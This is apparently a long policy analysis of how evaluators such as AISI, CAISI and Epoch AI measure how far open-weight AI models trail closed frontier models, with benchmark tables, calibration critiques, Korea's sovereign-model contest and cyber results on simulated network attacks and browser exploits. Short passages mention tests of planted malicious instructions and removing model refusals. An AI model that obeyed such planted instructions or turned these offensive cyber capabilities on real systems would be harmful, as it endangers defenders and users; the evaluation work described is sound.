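| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif's model had the highest index score of any from outside the United States and China. The ministry divided each index score by four, so a model would have needed 100 to earn all 25 points. The best model in the world had 63 at the time and would have earned less than 16. Motif led LG by 16.4 index points, which became 4.1 contest points.

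If the ministry had given full marks for matching the world's best score, Motif would still have come last, but by 0.8 points instead of 3.2. If it had set the score needed for full marks anywhere from about 44 to 56, LG would have been eliminated instead. The NIA tests hardly separated the teams, with 0.7 points between first and last.

The two user panels together decided the result. Ryu said the public panel had not affected who went through, and Motif is indeed still last without that panel's 10 points. It is also last without the experienced users' 15. But if both panels are left out, Motif rises to second, 0.1 points behind Upstage, and LG drops to last.

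Motif argued that people who knew who had made each model may have favoured well-known companies. Both panels gave Motif an average of about 2.8 out of 5, while the other teams got between 3.6 and 3.9. Brand recognition could explain that gap, but so could a worse product. The experienced users rated websites that the teams had built around their models, so a clumsy website would have lowered a good model's score, much as a poor scaffold does in a government test. Hiding the developers' names and putting every model behind the same interface would have separated these explanations.

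There had also been complaints about "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on a known test. Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026) reports that the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and that the firm found no evidence of memorisation or overfitting. This is modest reassurance, because the firm was checking its own index and practice on similar tasks is hard to detect.

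LG scored highest on the benchmarks in January, with 33.6 of 40 points, and lowest in August, with 20.6. In between, its rivals released new models, but the ministry also replaced most of the tests, including the one with self-chosen targets, on which LG had scored full marks. The two results therefore can't show whether LG's model fell behind or the new tests suited it less.

### What 95% of the frontier means

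A relative target needs to name a test as well as a reference model. Suppose a Korean model's odds of solving any task are a third of the frontier model's. At the pace implied by CAISI's scores for American models, that gap is about three and a half months of progress. The table shows how this Korean model would do on three tests. The last column gives the largest odds advantage the frontier model could have over a rival that still meets the 95% target.

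| Test | Frontier model | Korean model | Korean score as a share of the frontier's | Odds advantage the target allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly saturated | 99% | 97.1% | 98% | 6.3 times |
| Medium | 60% | 33.3% | 56% | 1.13 times |
| Hard | 20% | 7.7% | 38% | 1.07 times |

The Korean model passes comfortably on the first test and fails badly on the other two, although its ability relative to the frontier is the same on all three. On the nearly saturated test, a model can make six times as many mistakes as the frontier model and still reach 95% of its score. On the hard test, it has to nearly match the frontier model, scoring 19% against 20%. A ministry could therefore declare success or failure by choosing the test.

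The reference model also changes during the contest. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that a team would have needed more than 57 points on Artificial Analysis's index to meet the 95% target. That figure is based on Claude Fable 5's July score of 60. On 13 August, a Claude Opus model led the index with 63 points, which put the target at 59.9 and Motif's 47.4 at 75% of the best score.

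Revisions to the index can also make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. Fable 5's score fell to 50 when Artificial Analysis added private tests in September. Motif's August score of 47.4 is 95% of that, but it came from the earlier version of the index, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Setting the target in months instead of as a percentage would avoid some of these problems. The ministry could require a model to match the best one available six months earlier, on tests it had fixed in advance. The frontier would still move, but a team would know from the start which model it had to match. A large gap would also no longer appear as a small percentage on an easy test, though the ministry would still have to choose tests hard enough to tell the models apart.

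### A change of reference

The ministry has since moved towards an easier comparison. In October, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the National Assembly that the aim was to bring the contest's models closer to the open-weight models used around the world, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. A separate programme will get 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) to build a frontier model, but even that model is intended to rival the leading Chinese ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The ministry still plans to choose two of the contest's three remaining teams in February 2027.

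LG made a similar comparison in November, when it released K-EXAONE 2.5. In LG's own tests on AutomationBench, which measures how well models automate office tasks, the model scored 74.6. GLM-5.3 got 71.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 74.9. The Korea Times reported that LG's model was on par with both (*LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge*, 2026).

*LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) was more cautious. GLM-5.3 was ahead on three of the four tests LG published, and the DeepSeek model was a lightweight version, not the company's best. LG's previous model had scored only 16.9 on AutomationBench eight weeks earlier. An improvement that large may be real, but one would also expect it if LG had concentrated on that kind of task, so the third round should include tests LG didn't choose.

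### What a funder wants to find

The ministry pays the teams and also tells the public how well they are doing. It lists Korea's third place in international AI rankings among its own achievements. In August, Ryu said the gap between the teams' models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). In October, while the 4.7 trillion won awaited National Assembly approval, he said the gap had widened since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

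Both statements could be true, because Ryu counted from a different date in each. But each suited the ministry when Ryu made it, since good results help a funder defend past spending and a wide gap helps it ask for more money.

A security body has more to fear from missing a dangerous model than from raising a false alarm, so it has a reason to choose tests in fields such as hacking, put more effort into elicitation and concentrate on the strongest model it can find. These choices tend to shorten the measured lag. National pride can have the opposite effect, as it might at CAISI.

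Agreeing the criteria with the teams in advance, as the Korean ministry did, makes it harder to change the rules to suit a favourite, but it also lets the contestants influence the tests. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, suggested using scores from Artificial Analysis's index as a pass mark or for no more than 20–30% of the total. Otherwise, he said, the national budget would be "optimised" for a foreign leaderboard (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*).

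His advice makes sense for a ministry that wants Korean companies and public offices to use the winning models. In August, expert and user evaluations made up 60 of the 100 points, and 15 of the experts' 35 points were for a team's expected contribution to the wider economy and AI industry. The same scoring would be a poor guide for a security evaluator. If AISI or CAISI watched only the three surviving teams among Korean developers, it would miss Motif, whose model had beaten all of theirs by at least ten points on the Artificial Analysis index.

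## How well the estimates have held up

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The same test can apply to estimates of lags. If an evaluator gives ranges with 80% confidence, better measurements made later should fall inside those ranges about 80% of the time.

The lags that AISI and CAISI report can't be tested this way. CAISI gives 95% margins of error for models' scores but not for the lag in months. AISI's "4 to 7 months" for GLM-5.2 runs from the lag on one kind of test to the lag on another, and AISI doesn't say how likely the true lag is to fall within that range. Outsiders can still check whether evaluators agree about the same model, and whether open-weight developers went on to do what the estimates implied.

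### The surprise of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about one-thirtieth of the cost. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's September 2024 preview of o1 and less than two months after the full version, released that December.

DeepSeek's R1 was much closer to the frontier than many people expected. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it found that the lag had averaged only three months since January 2023, two years before R1's release. The two studies used different methods, so the difference between their results doesn't show how wrong the first estimate was. But if the later figure is right, open models were already close to the frontier before R1, and people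 were surprised partly because the gap had been poorly measured.

DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier, in December 2024, was also a hint. It scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 129.4 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship general-purpose model. Epoch AI calculated these scores well after both models were released, and OpenAI's reasoning models were already stronger than GPT-4o. Still, an evaluator who tested V3 thoroughly that winter would have had a reason to watch DeepSeek's next release.

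There is no public British government estimate from that time to check. AISI described its July 2026 comparison as its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed frontier models in cyber security.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, and the American models solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks. NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

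Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November, and published the model's scores beside those of the earlier models. The table shows scores on six of the eight benchmarks, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 (Jan 2025) | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
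| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

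The original R1 was weak at tasks that require many steps and tools, despite its strength in reasoning. It solved a quarter of the software tasks and a sixth of the Cybench tasks. DeepSeek's May update more than doubled the Cybench score and added 19 points to the software score. An evaluator who judged R1 weak at hacking in January would have been right, but that judgement would have been out of date within four months.

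CAISI's broad conclusion that DeepSeek trailed the American frontier is sound, since GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight benchmarks. The conclusion is less true of American models in general, because V3.1 beat OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on six of the eight and lost only on the two cyber tests.

CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release and a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI didn't give a lag in months, but K2 Thinking did worse than Opus 4 on both cyber tests and on SWE-Bench Verified. Anthropic had released Opus 4 five and a half months earlier, so the lag on those tests was longer than that. On SMT 2025, K2 Thinking matched GPT-5, which was three months old, so the lag on that test was at most three months. The cyber result is consistent with the lag of six to ten months that AISI found in its unpublished 2025 tests.

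The claim that K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model is harder to confirm. On the index Epoch AI published in May 2026, it scores 145.6, while Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model Alibaba released in July 2025, scores 145.8. The margins of error are several points wide, so either model could be better. CAISI's published capability scores for K2 Thinking include no Alibaba model, so they don't show whether it was better than Alibaba's models.

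CAISI's findings about cost and security applied to particular models, not to Chinese developers in general. According to CADE, American models in September 2025 cost about a third less than DeepSeek's for similar work. By May 2026, CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. However, American closed models were better at withstanding attacks tailored to each model.

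### Several lags for the same model

DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 have each received several estimates. The figure for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, comes from the testing company Vals. Tom's Hardware reported that GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

| Model | Source of the scores | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
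|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Five domains combined | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Vals | Command-line tasks | About 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber tasks, mostly short | 4 |
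| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains combined | About 6 |

Some of these estimates differ but are compatible, because they measure different abilities. A model can be four months behind at short hacking tasks and seven months behind at long attacks. The only quantity that two governments measured separately was GLM-5.2's ability on mostly short cyber tasks, and both found it four months behind. That is encouraging, but one agreement can't show how often the two institutes would agree.

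The estimates for coding conflict. GLM-5.2 appeared to be about two months behind on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, it fell well short of Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. An outside company's Terminal-Bench result came close to confirming that claim, while CAISI's PortBench result contradicted it. The tests cover different work, and the public one is easier to prepare for. For someone choosing a coding model, the more relevant result depends on which test is closer to their own work.

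The results for V4-Pro's cyber ability are also hard to reconcile. CAISI put the model eight months behind overall even though it did well in mathematics and science, so it must have been more than eight months behind in some other domains. Its hacking score of 32% was one of its weakest results. But AISI found a lag of only five months on short cyber tasks. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of puzzles, and Import AI read AISI's chart as allowing a lag of up to eight months.

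CAISI's own scores are also a reason to doubt its eight-month estimate, which it reached by judging V4-Pro similar to GPT-5. V4-Pro beat GPT-5 on all four benchmarks that the reports on K2 Thinking and V4-Pro have in common.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, published December 2025 | V4-Pro, published 2026 | V4-Pro's odds of success ÷ GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0% | 73.6% | 1.6 |
| GPQA | 86.9% | 90.4% | 1.4 |
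| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 95.7% | 2.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97.1% | 3.0 |

For the two models to be equal overall, GPT-5 must have done better on the remaining tests. CAISI has published no GPT-5 scores on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 or the hacking puzzles, which are the tests that lowered V4-Pro's overall score most. CAISI may also have changed its settings between the two reports, in which case GPT-5 might score higher now than it did in 2025. The eight-month estimate could be right, but publishing GPT-5's results on the full suite would make it much more convincing.

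### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, half the lag CAISI estimated for V4-Pro. Much of the difference comes from how each organization decides when one model has caught up with another.

For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counts the time since that date as the day's lag. The published figure is the average of these daily lags. To judge significance, Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. If the open-weight model scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.

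This rule favors the open-weight model when the estimates are uncertain, because a model that scores below a closed model in 94 of 100 recalculations still counts as level with it. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

The rule also has an odd consequence for developers whose models few people test. Let *d* be the number of points by which the open-weight model trails, and *s* the standard error of that difference. If the recalculated differences roughly follow a normal distribution, the model counts as caught up whenever

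d ≤ 1.645 × s

The rule allows a deficit of about 1.6 points when the standard error is one point, and 3.3 points when it is two. GPT-5.5 scored 8.2 points more than GPT-5 and came out 8.5 months later, so one point corresponded to about a month. Doubling the standard error from one point to two would therefore shorten the measured lag by nearly two months, even if the model were no better. A small developer with only a few benchmark results could look closer to the frontier simply because its model's score was less certain.

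Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of four months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models. The strict rule and these two biases could account for most of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate and CAISI's eight months. CAISI's figure is also for one model on one date, whereas Epoch AI tracks whichever open-weight model is best.

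Other estimates from Epoch AI show that the gap depends on the subject tested. In September 2026 it found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and in October it found them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The more relevant figure for a person with one computer comes from a different study, from August 2025, which found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip caught up with the frontier within a year.

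### Agreement on the lag, disagreement on the trend

Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, which seems to support Epoch AI's estimate of four months. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete half the time. Closed models had reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open models were reaching the same length about four months later.

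But Mozilla's trends imply that the gap is closing fast. It calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At the closed models' rate, a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling (4.4 ÷ 5.5). Open models gain about 0.075 of a doubling on closed models each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5), so they would catch up in about 11 months. At the same rates, the lag in September 2025 would have been about nine months.

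Epoch AI's figures show the opposite trend, with the gap averaging three months up to October 2025 and widening to four months in early 2026. The two organisations agree on the size of the gap in 2026 but disagree on how it had changed before then, and so on what is likely to happen next.

Mozilla's implied forecast is also fragile. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes METR's own finding that AI's software ability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If closed models improve at that rate instead of Mozilla's 5.5 months, open models would need almost five years to catch up. Mozilla doesn't publish either date as a prediction, and neither deserves much trust, because even a well-measured lag is a poor guide to the future when the trends are uncertain.

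AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave its first published range for the gap between open and closed models, four to eight months "according to external data". By then AISI had its own cyber results for models released up to September, which showed a gap of six to ten months, but it didn't publish that range until the following July. Both ranges could be right, because the external data was not specific to cyber security. But a reader worried about hacking would have come away with too low an estimate of the gap.

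### August to November 2026

If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated, they would have matched the April 2026 jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026.

AISI didn't make this forecast, and it warned against using its result as one. But Andrew Strait, one of its senior officials, had already said publicly that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind, and that he expected them to catch up with Mythos and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 within months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, 4 June). Adding five to seven months to April gives September to November.

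The table compares the two closed models with the best open-weight results on AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", and on ExploitBench.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3, July | GLM-5.3, August, by Z.ai's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", full completions | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | No result |
| "The Last Ones", average steps | 22 in the first test | No figure | 17 | No result |
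| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% | 32.2% | 54.4% |

The closed models' results are also uncertain. In April, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" three times. A month later, Help Net Security reported six completions. It also reported three completions of a second range, an attack on an industrial control system, which the model had failed at first. The rise on "The Last Ones" may be due to chance, since two sets of ten runs by an unchanged model would differ by three or more completions about 26% of the time.

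K3's result came just before the window opened. Its one completion is not clearly worse than Mythos Preview's initial three, since equally reliable models would differ by at least that much about 39% of the time. The average number of steps distinguishes the models better. In April, according to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. K3 averaged 17, about level with that model, which was released five months earlier, and below Mythos Preview. K3 scored below both closed models on ExploitBench.

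The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for K3's weakness in cyber tasks. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as White House officials allege, it would have collected few answers about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block them. K3 could then do well on general tests without acquiring the same cyber ability. Nobody has publicly proved the allegation. If the explanation is correct, then for any developer that relies on distillation, the lag on general tests is a poor guide to the lag in cyber ability.

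Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.3 would put an open-weight developer inside the window. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's reported ExploitBench score as 54.4%. That is well above CAISI's score for GPT-5.5 and three points below its score for Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, which tests vulnerability detection, Z.ai reported 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at 83.8%.

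The ExploitBench figures come from different testers, so they may not be comparable. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% only a month earlier, and Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model with more training, according to Baptista and Chen. A rise to two and a half times that score would be remarkable. But Z.ai scored Mythos 5 at 78.0%, close to the 76.2% average that UK AISI and CAISI found for the leading American models, so its version of the test doesn't seem to produce wildly different scores for strong models.

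Independent evidence about GLM-5.3 is mixed. Epoch AI found on 16 October that its cyber scores matched those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. That means January or February if counted back from the model's August release, before the April jump, or mid-March to mid-April if counted back from the date of the finding, which overlaps with the jump. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks in Irregular's tests, which suggested progress like that of closed models from GPT-5.2 onwards, and GPT-5.2 came out well before the jump.

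In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. In July, neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 had gained full control of the target on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The Firefox study shows a real danger, but not how far the model lags behind closed ones, because it tested a different browser from ExploitBench and gives no date at which a closed model could first do the same.

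KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects. The ranking supports Z.ai's claims about coding more than its claims about hacking.

An open-weight model probably reached GPT-5.5's level in at least some cyber tasks by November. No independent evaluator has shown that one matched Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that none has. AISI and CAISI could resolve much of this uncertainty by running GLM-5.3 on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench.

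Claims to have matched Mythos need independent checks. In June, the Chinese security company 360 said its Tulongfeng system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, had equivalent capabilities, Baptista and Chen reported. That would have put 360 two months behind Mythos, but nobody had independently verified the claim.

Events outside the laboratory can't replace laboratory tests. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October became known as "Black October", and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the point when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. Evaluators can't tell from these disclosures when open-weight models reached a given level of capability unless investigators establish which models were used to find the vulnerabilities.

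### Which way evaluators have missed

AISI has had to revise some of its estimates of frontier models, always upwards. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task these models could complete doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Help Net Security reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed the new trend. AISI also expected no public model to complete its Zero Energy range in 2026, but two have done so.

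AISI deserves some credit for its caveats. In the body of its December report, it described the eight months as an upper bound, so a faster pace didn't contradict it, but it left that qualification out of the executive summary. AISI also acknowledged in the report that it may generally underestimate the ceiling of models' capabilities.

These misses concern closed models. They can't reveal whether AISI underestimates open-weight developers by more, which is what would make its lags too long.

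### What a real test of calibration would need

None of the AISI or CAISI assessments of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot checks an earlier estimate of a model's lag against a later, more thorough test of the same model. AISI's July 2026 comparison puts new models beside its 2025 results, which shows how the gap changed but not whether the 2025 results were right.

Open-weight models are easier to retest than closed ones because anyone who saved the weights can run exactly the same model years later, while a developer can withdraw or alter a closed model. An evaluator could retest GLM-5.2 after six months with better scaffolds, larger token budgets and further training to see how much ability the first test missed. The evaluator would need to retest the closed comparison models in the same way, and to arrange continued access to them with their developers.

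An evaluator who used only a simple scaffold could have placed a developer a generation too low, although closed models would usually have been underestimated too. AISI compared a simple scaffold with the best ones that outsiders had built for SWE-bench, a software benchmark. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a simple scaffold had not matched the previous generation in the best one. The difference had shrunk in AISI's latest tests, perhaps because the benchmark was nearly saturated.

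Evaluators would also have to commit to forecasts in advance. Strait's "matter of months" has no end date, so it can hardly turn out to be wrong. A useful forecast would name the test, the score, the date and the probability. For example, AISI might give a 70% chance that an open-weight model will complete "The Last Ones" in at least six of ten runs by 30 June 2027. It could also make a forecast for each new estimate, such as an 80% chance that a thorough retest of GLM-5.3 will change its estimated lag by less than two months.

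Scoring these forecasts reliably would take time, because a short record can hide a large error. Suppose an evaluator claims 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Over ten forecasts, it would have about a one in six chance of getting at least eight right and so looking well calibrated. Detecting an error that large fairly reliably takes about 30 forecasts. AISI and CAISI have published lags for only a few models, but they could reach 30 sooner by making several forecasts about each release, provided the forecasts don't all depend on the same event.

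The results would be most useful if evaluators published error rates that show the direction of the errors as well as their size. If retests shortened the estimated lag for nine models out of ten, evaluators could correct the first estimates for that bias. They would need to report a wider range if retests shortened the lag for some models and lengthened it for others.

The forecasts should include some developers that nobody expects to lead. Apart from the misjudgement of open models before R1, every estimate in the record concerns a company evaluators were already watching. An evaluator could be well calibrated about Z.ai and still not know how often it overlooks smaller companies. It could find out by picking a few lesser-known developers at random each year, predicting their scores and then testing them.

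## Publishing an estimate and the cost of getting it wrong

Few of the people who act on an estimate read the report behind it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is 21 pages long, and a minister or a hospital's head of security will probably see only one sentence of it, often in someone else's words. Evaluators can work carefully at every earlier step and still mislead people if that sentence leaves out what they tested or how sure they were.

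### How findings lose their caveats

CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it "probably" had the highest cyber capabilities of any. The caution is sensible, because no evaluator can test every open-weight model. But CAISI doesn't explain what probability it means, so one reader may assume 55% and another 90%. CAISI also wrote, without a similar hedge, that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities "are similar to" those of GPT-5.2, and readers have to calculate the lag in months from that comparison themselves.

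The error bars are also easy to misread. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI drew 95% intervals on its charts of combined ability but standard errors, which are about half as wide, on its charts of individual benchmarks. The ExploitBench chart in the joint report on Kimi K3 has 95% intervals. CAISI labels each chart correctly, but a reader who compared the two ExploitBench charts without reading the captions would think K3's score was much less certain than GLM-5.2's. Evaluators have no settled convention. NIST, CAISI's parent body, acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

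CAISI's summary page for DeepSeek V4-Pro opens with the finding that the model's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months", and gives no margin of error for that figure. The Decoder turned this estimate for one company's model into a claim about a country with the headline "China is falling behind in the AI race", although it also warned that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

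The joint report on Kimi K3 lost more of its meaning when it was cited publicly. UK AISI and CAISI put the word "preliminary" in the title, tested only cyber ability and did not estimate the model's lag in months. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department contains CAISI, cited the report publicly. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, backed him on X, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop and that American frontier models were still ahead, by even more counting what laboratories had not released. He concluded that Trump's light approach to regulation was working.

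Sacks may be right about unreleased models, since American laboratories do hold some back. But the two institutes didn't measure that gap, and they didn't test K3 in mathematics, science or ordinary programming. Their results support only the narrower claim that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking.

The Decoder led its coverage of the same report with K3 trailing American models by a wide margin, while TechInformed led with K3 completing a simulated network attack. Both headlines were accurate, but a defender who saw only the first might relax, and one who saw only the second might not learn that the attack succeeded in one of ten attempts, on a network without defenders.

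### A finding that can be shortened safely

Evaluators can write the short version of a finding themselves, even though they can't control headlines. The example below shows how a finding on GLM-5.2's cyber ability might read. The test results and settings are AISI's, but the probability and range are invented because neither institute has published either for the lag.

On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performs about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and on a long simulated attack, about as well as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Evaluators gave it five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and did not tune their tools to the model or train it further. There is an 80% chance that a more thorough test would put the lag on short tasks between two and five months. The lag is more likely to be under four months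 than over, because users can retrain this model and remove its refusals. These results do not cover subjects other than hacking, or attacks on networks with active defenders.

A summary for a minister could read "about four months behind on short hacking tasks, and possibly only two". This keeps the two details people most often drop, the type of task and the more worrying end of the range.

The official reports already include parts of this. AISI gave the likely direction of its error and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI described the results of its refusal tests on GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

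The developer also has an interest in the wording. CAISI prints a developer's own claims beside its findings, so readers can see where they disagree. For three of the four topics in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own. A ten-person company might have none, and it could lose customers it can't easily replace because of a mistaken government finding. Evaluators could send such a company the settings and a few failed attempts before publication and ask whether anything looks broken. This would also catch some errors that make a model look weaker than it is.

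### Planning for eight months and having four

AISI values the lag as preparation time for defenders, and an estimate that is too long can ruin their plans.

Suppose a new closed model can exploit old software that runs on 240 of a hospital group's computers. The group has read that open-weight models are eight months behind, so it plans to spend two months listing the affected computers, two months testing replacements, and four months replacing 60 computers a month.

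An open-weight model with the same ability appears after four months, half the time the hospital expected. The group has finished its lists and tests but hasn't replaced any of the 240 vulnerable computers, because the plan left that work until the end. The number of vulnerable computers then falls steadily to zero over the next four months, an average of 120, which comes to 480 computer-months of exposure.

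Readers can easily mistake an average across subjects for an estimate about one of them. In May, CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was eight months behind, averaged over five subjects. In July, both institutes estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber tasks. A hospital that applied the May figure to its own security would have planned for eight months rather than four.

If the hospital also hears of the danger a month late, a true lag of four months leaves it only three to prepare.

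A low estimate can also affect which developers the rules cover. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and a government report that underrated the model would support that argument. Officials who believe open-weight developers are far behind also have less reason to include them in a testing programme. The White House framework already leaves them out, and an estimate that overstates how far behind they are would make that decision look safer than it is.

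Once a model's weights have been released, nobody can recall them, even if evaluators later correct their estimate. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* pointed out that a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it indefinitely, so new restrictions would probably apply only to later releases. A criminal group that has downloaded a model can also keep running it.

Evaluators have a reason to publish early even if the result is rough. CAISI (2026) reports that it completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, 31 days after the model and its weights came out. The joint report on K3 appeared a week after the launch and four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights. The institutes had to accept fewer tests and a wider interval, but defenders got a warning while K3 was still available only through servers that others controlled.

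### What a rating that is too high costs

If the open-weight model takes eight months after all, a hospital that rushed has wasted some money. The greater harm comes when governments restrict models because they overestimate the danger.

According to Straight Arrow News, American officials discussed requiring licences to use software from some Chinese AI companies, and an order that would let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that these measures would stifle innovation won the argument, but Kimi K3 reopened it. Thorbecke reported in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were "on the table".

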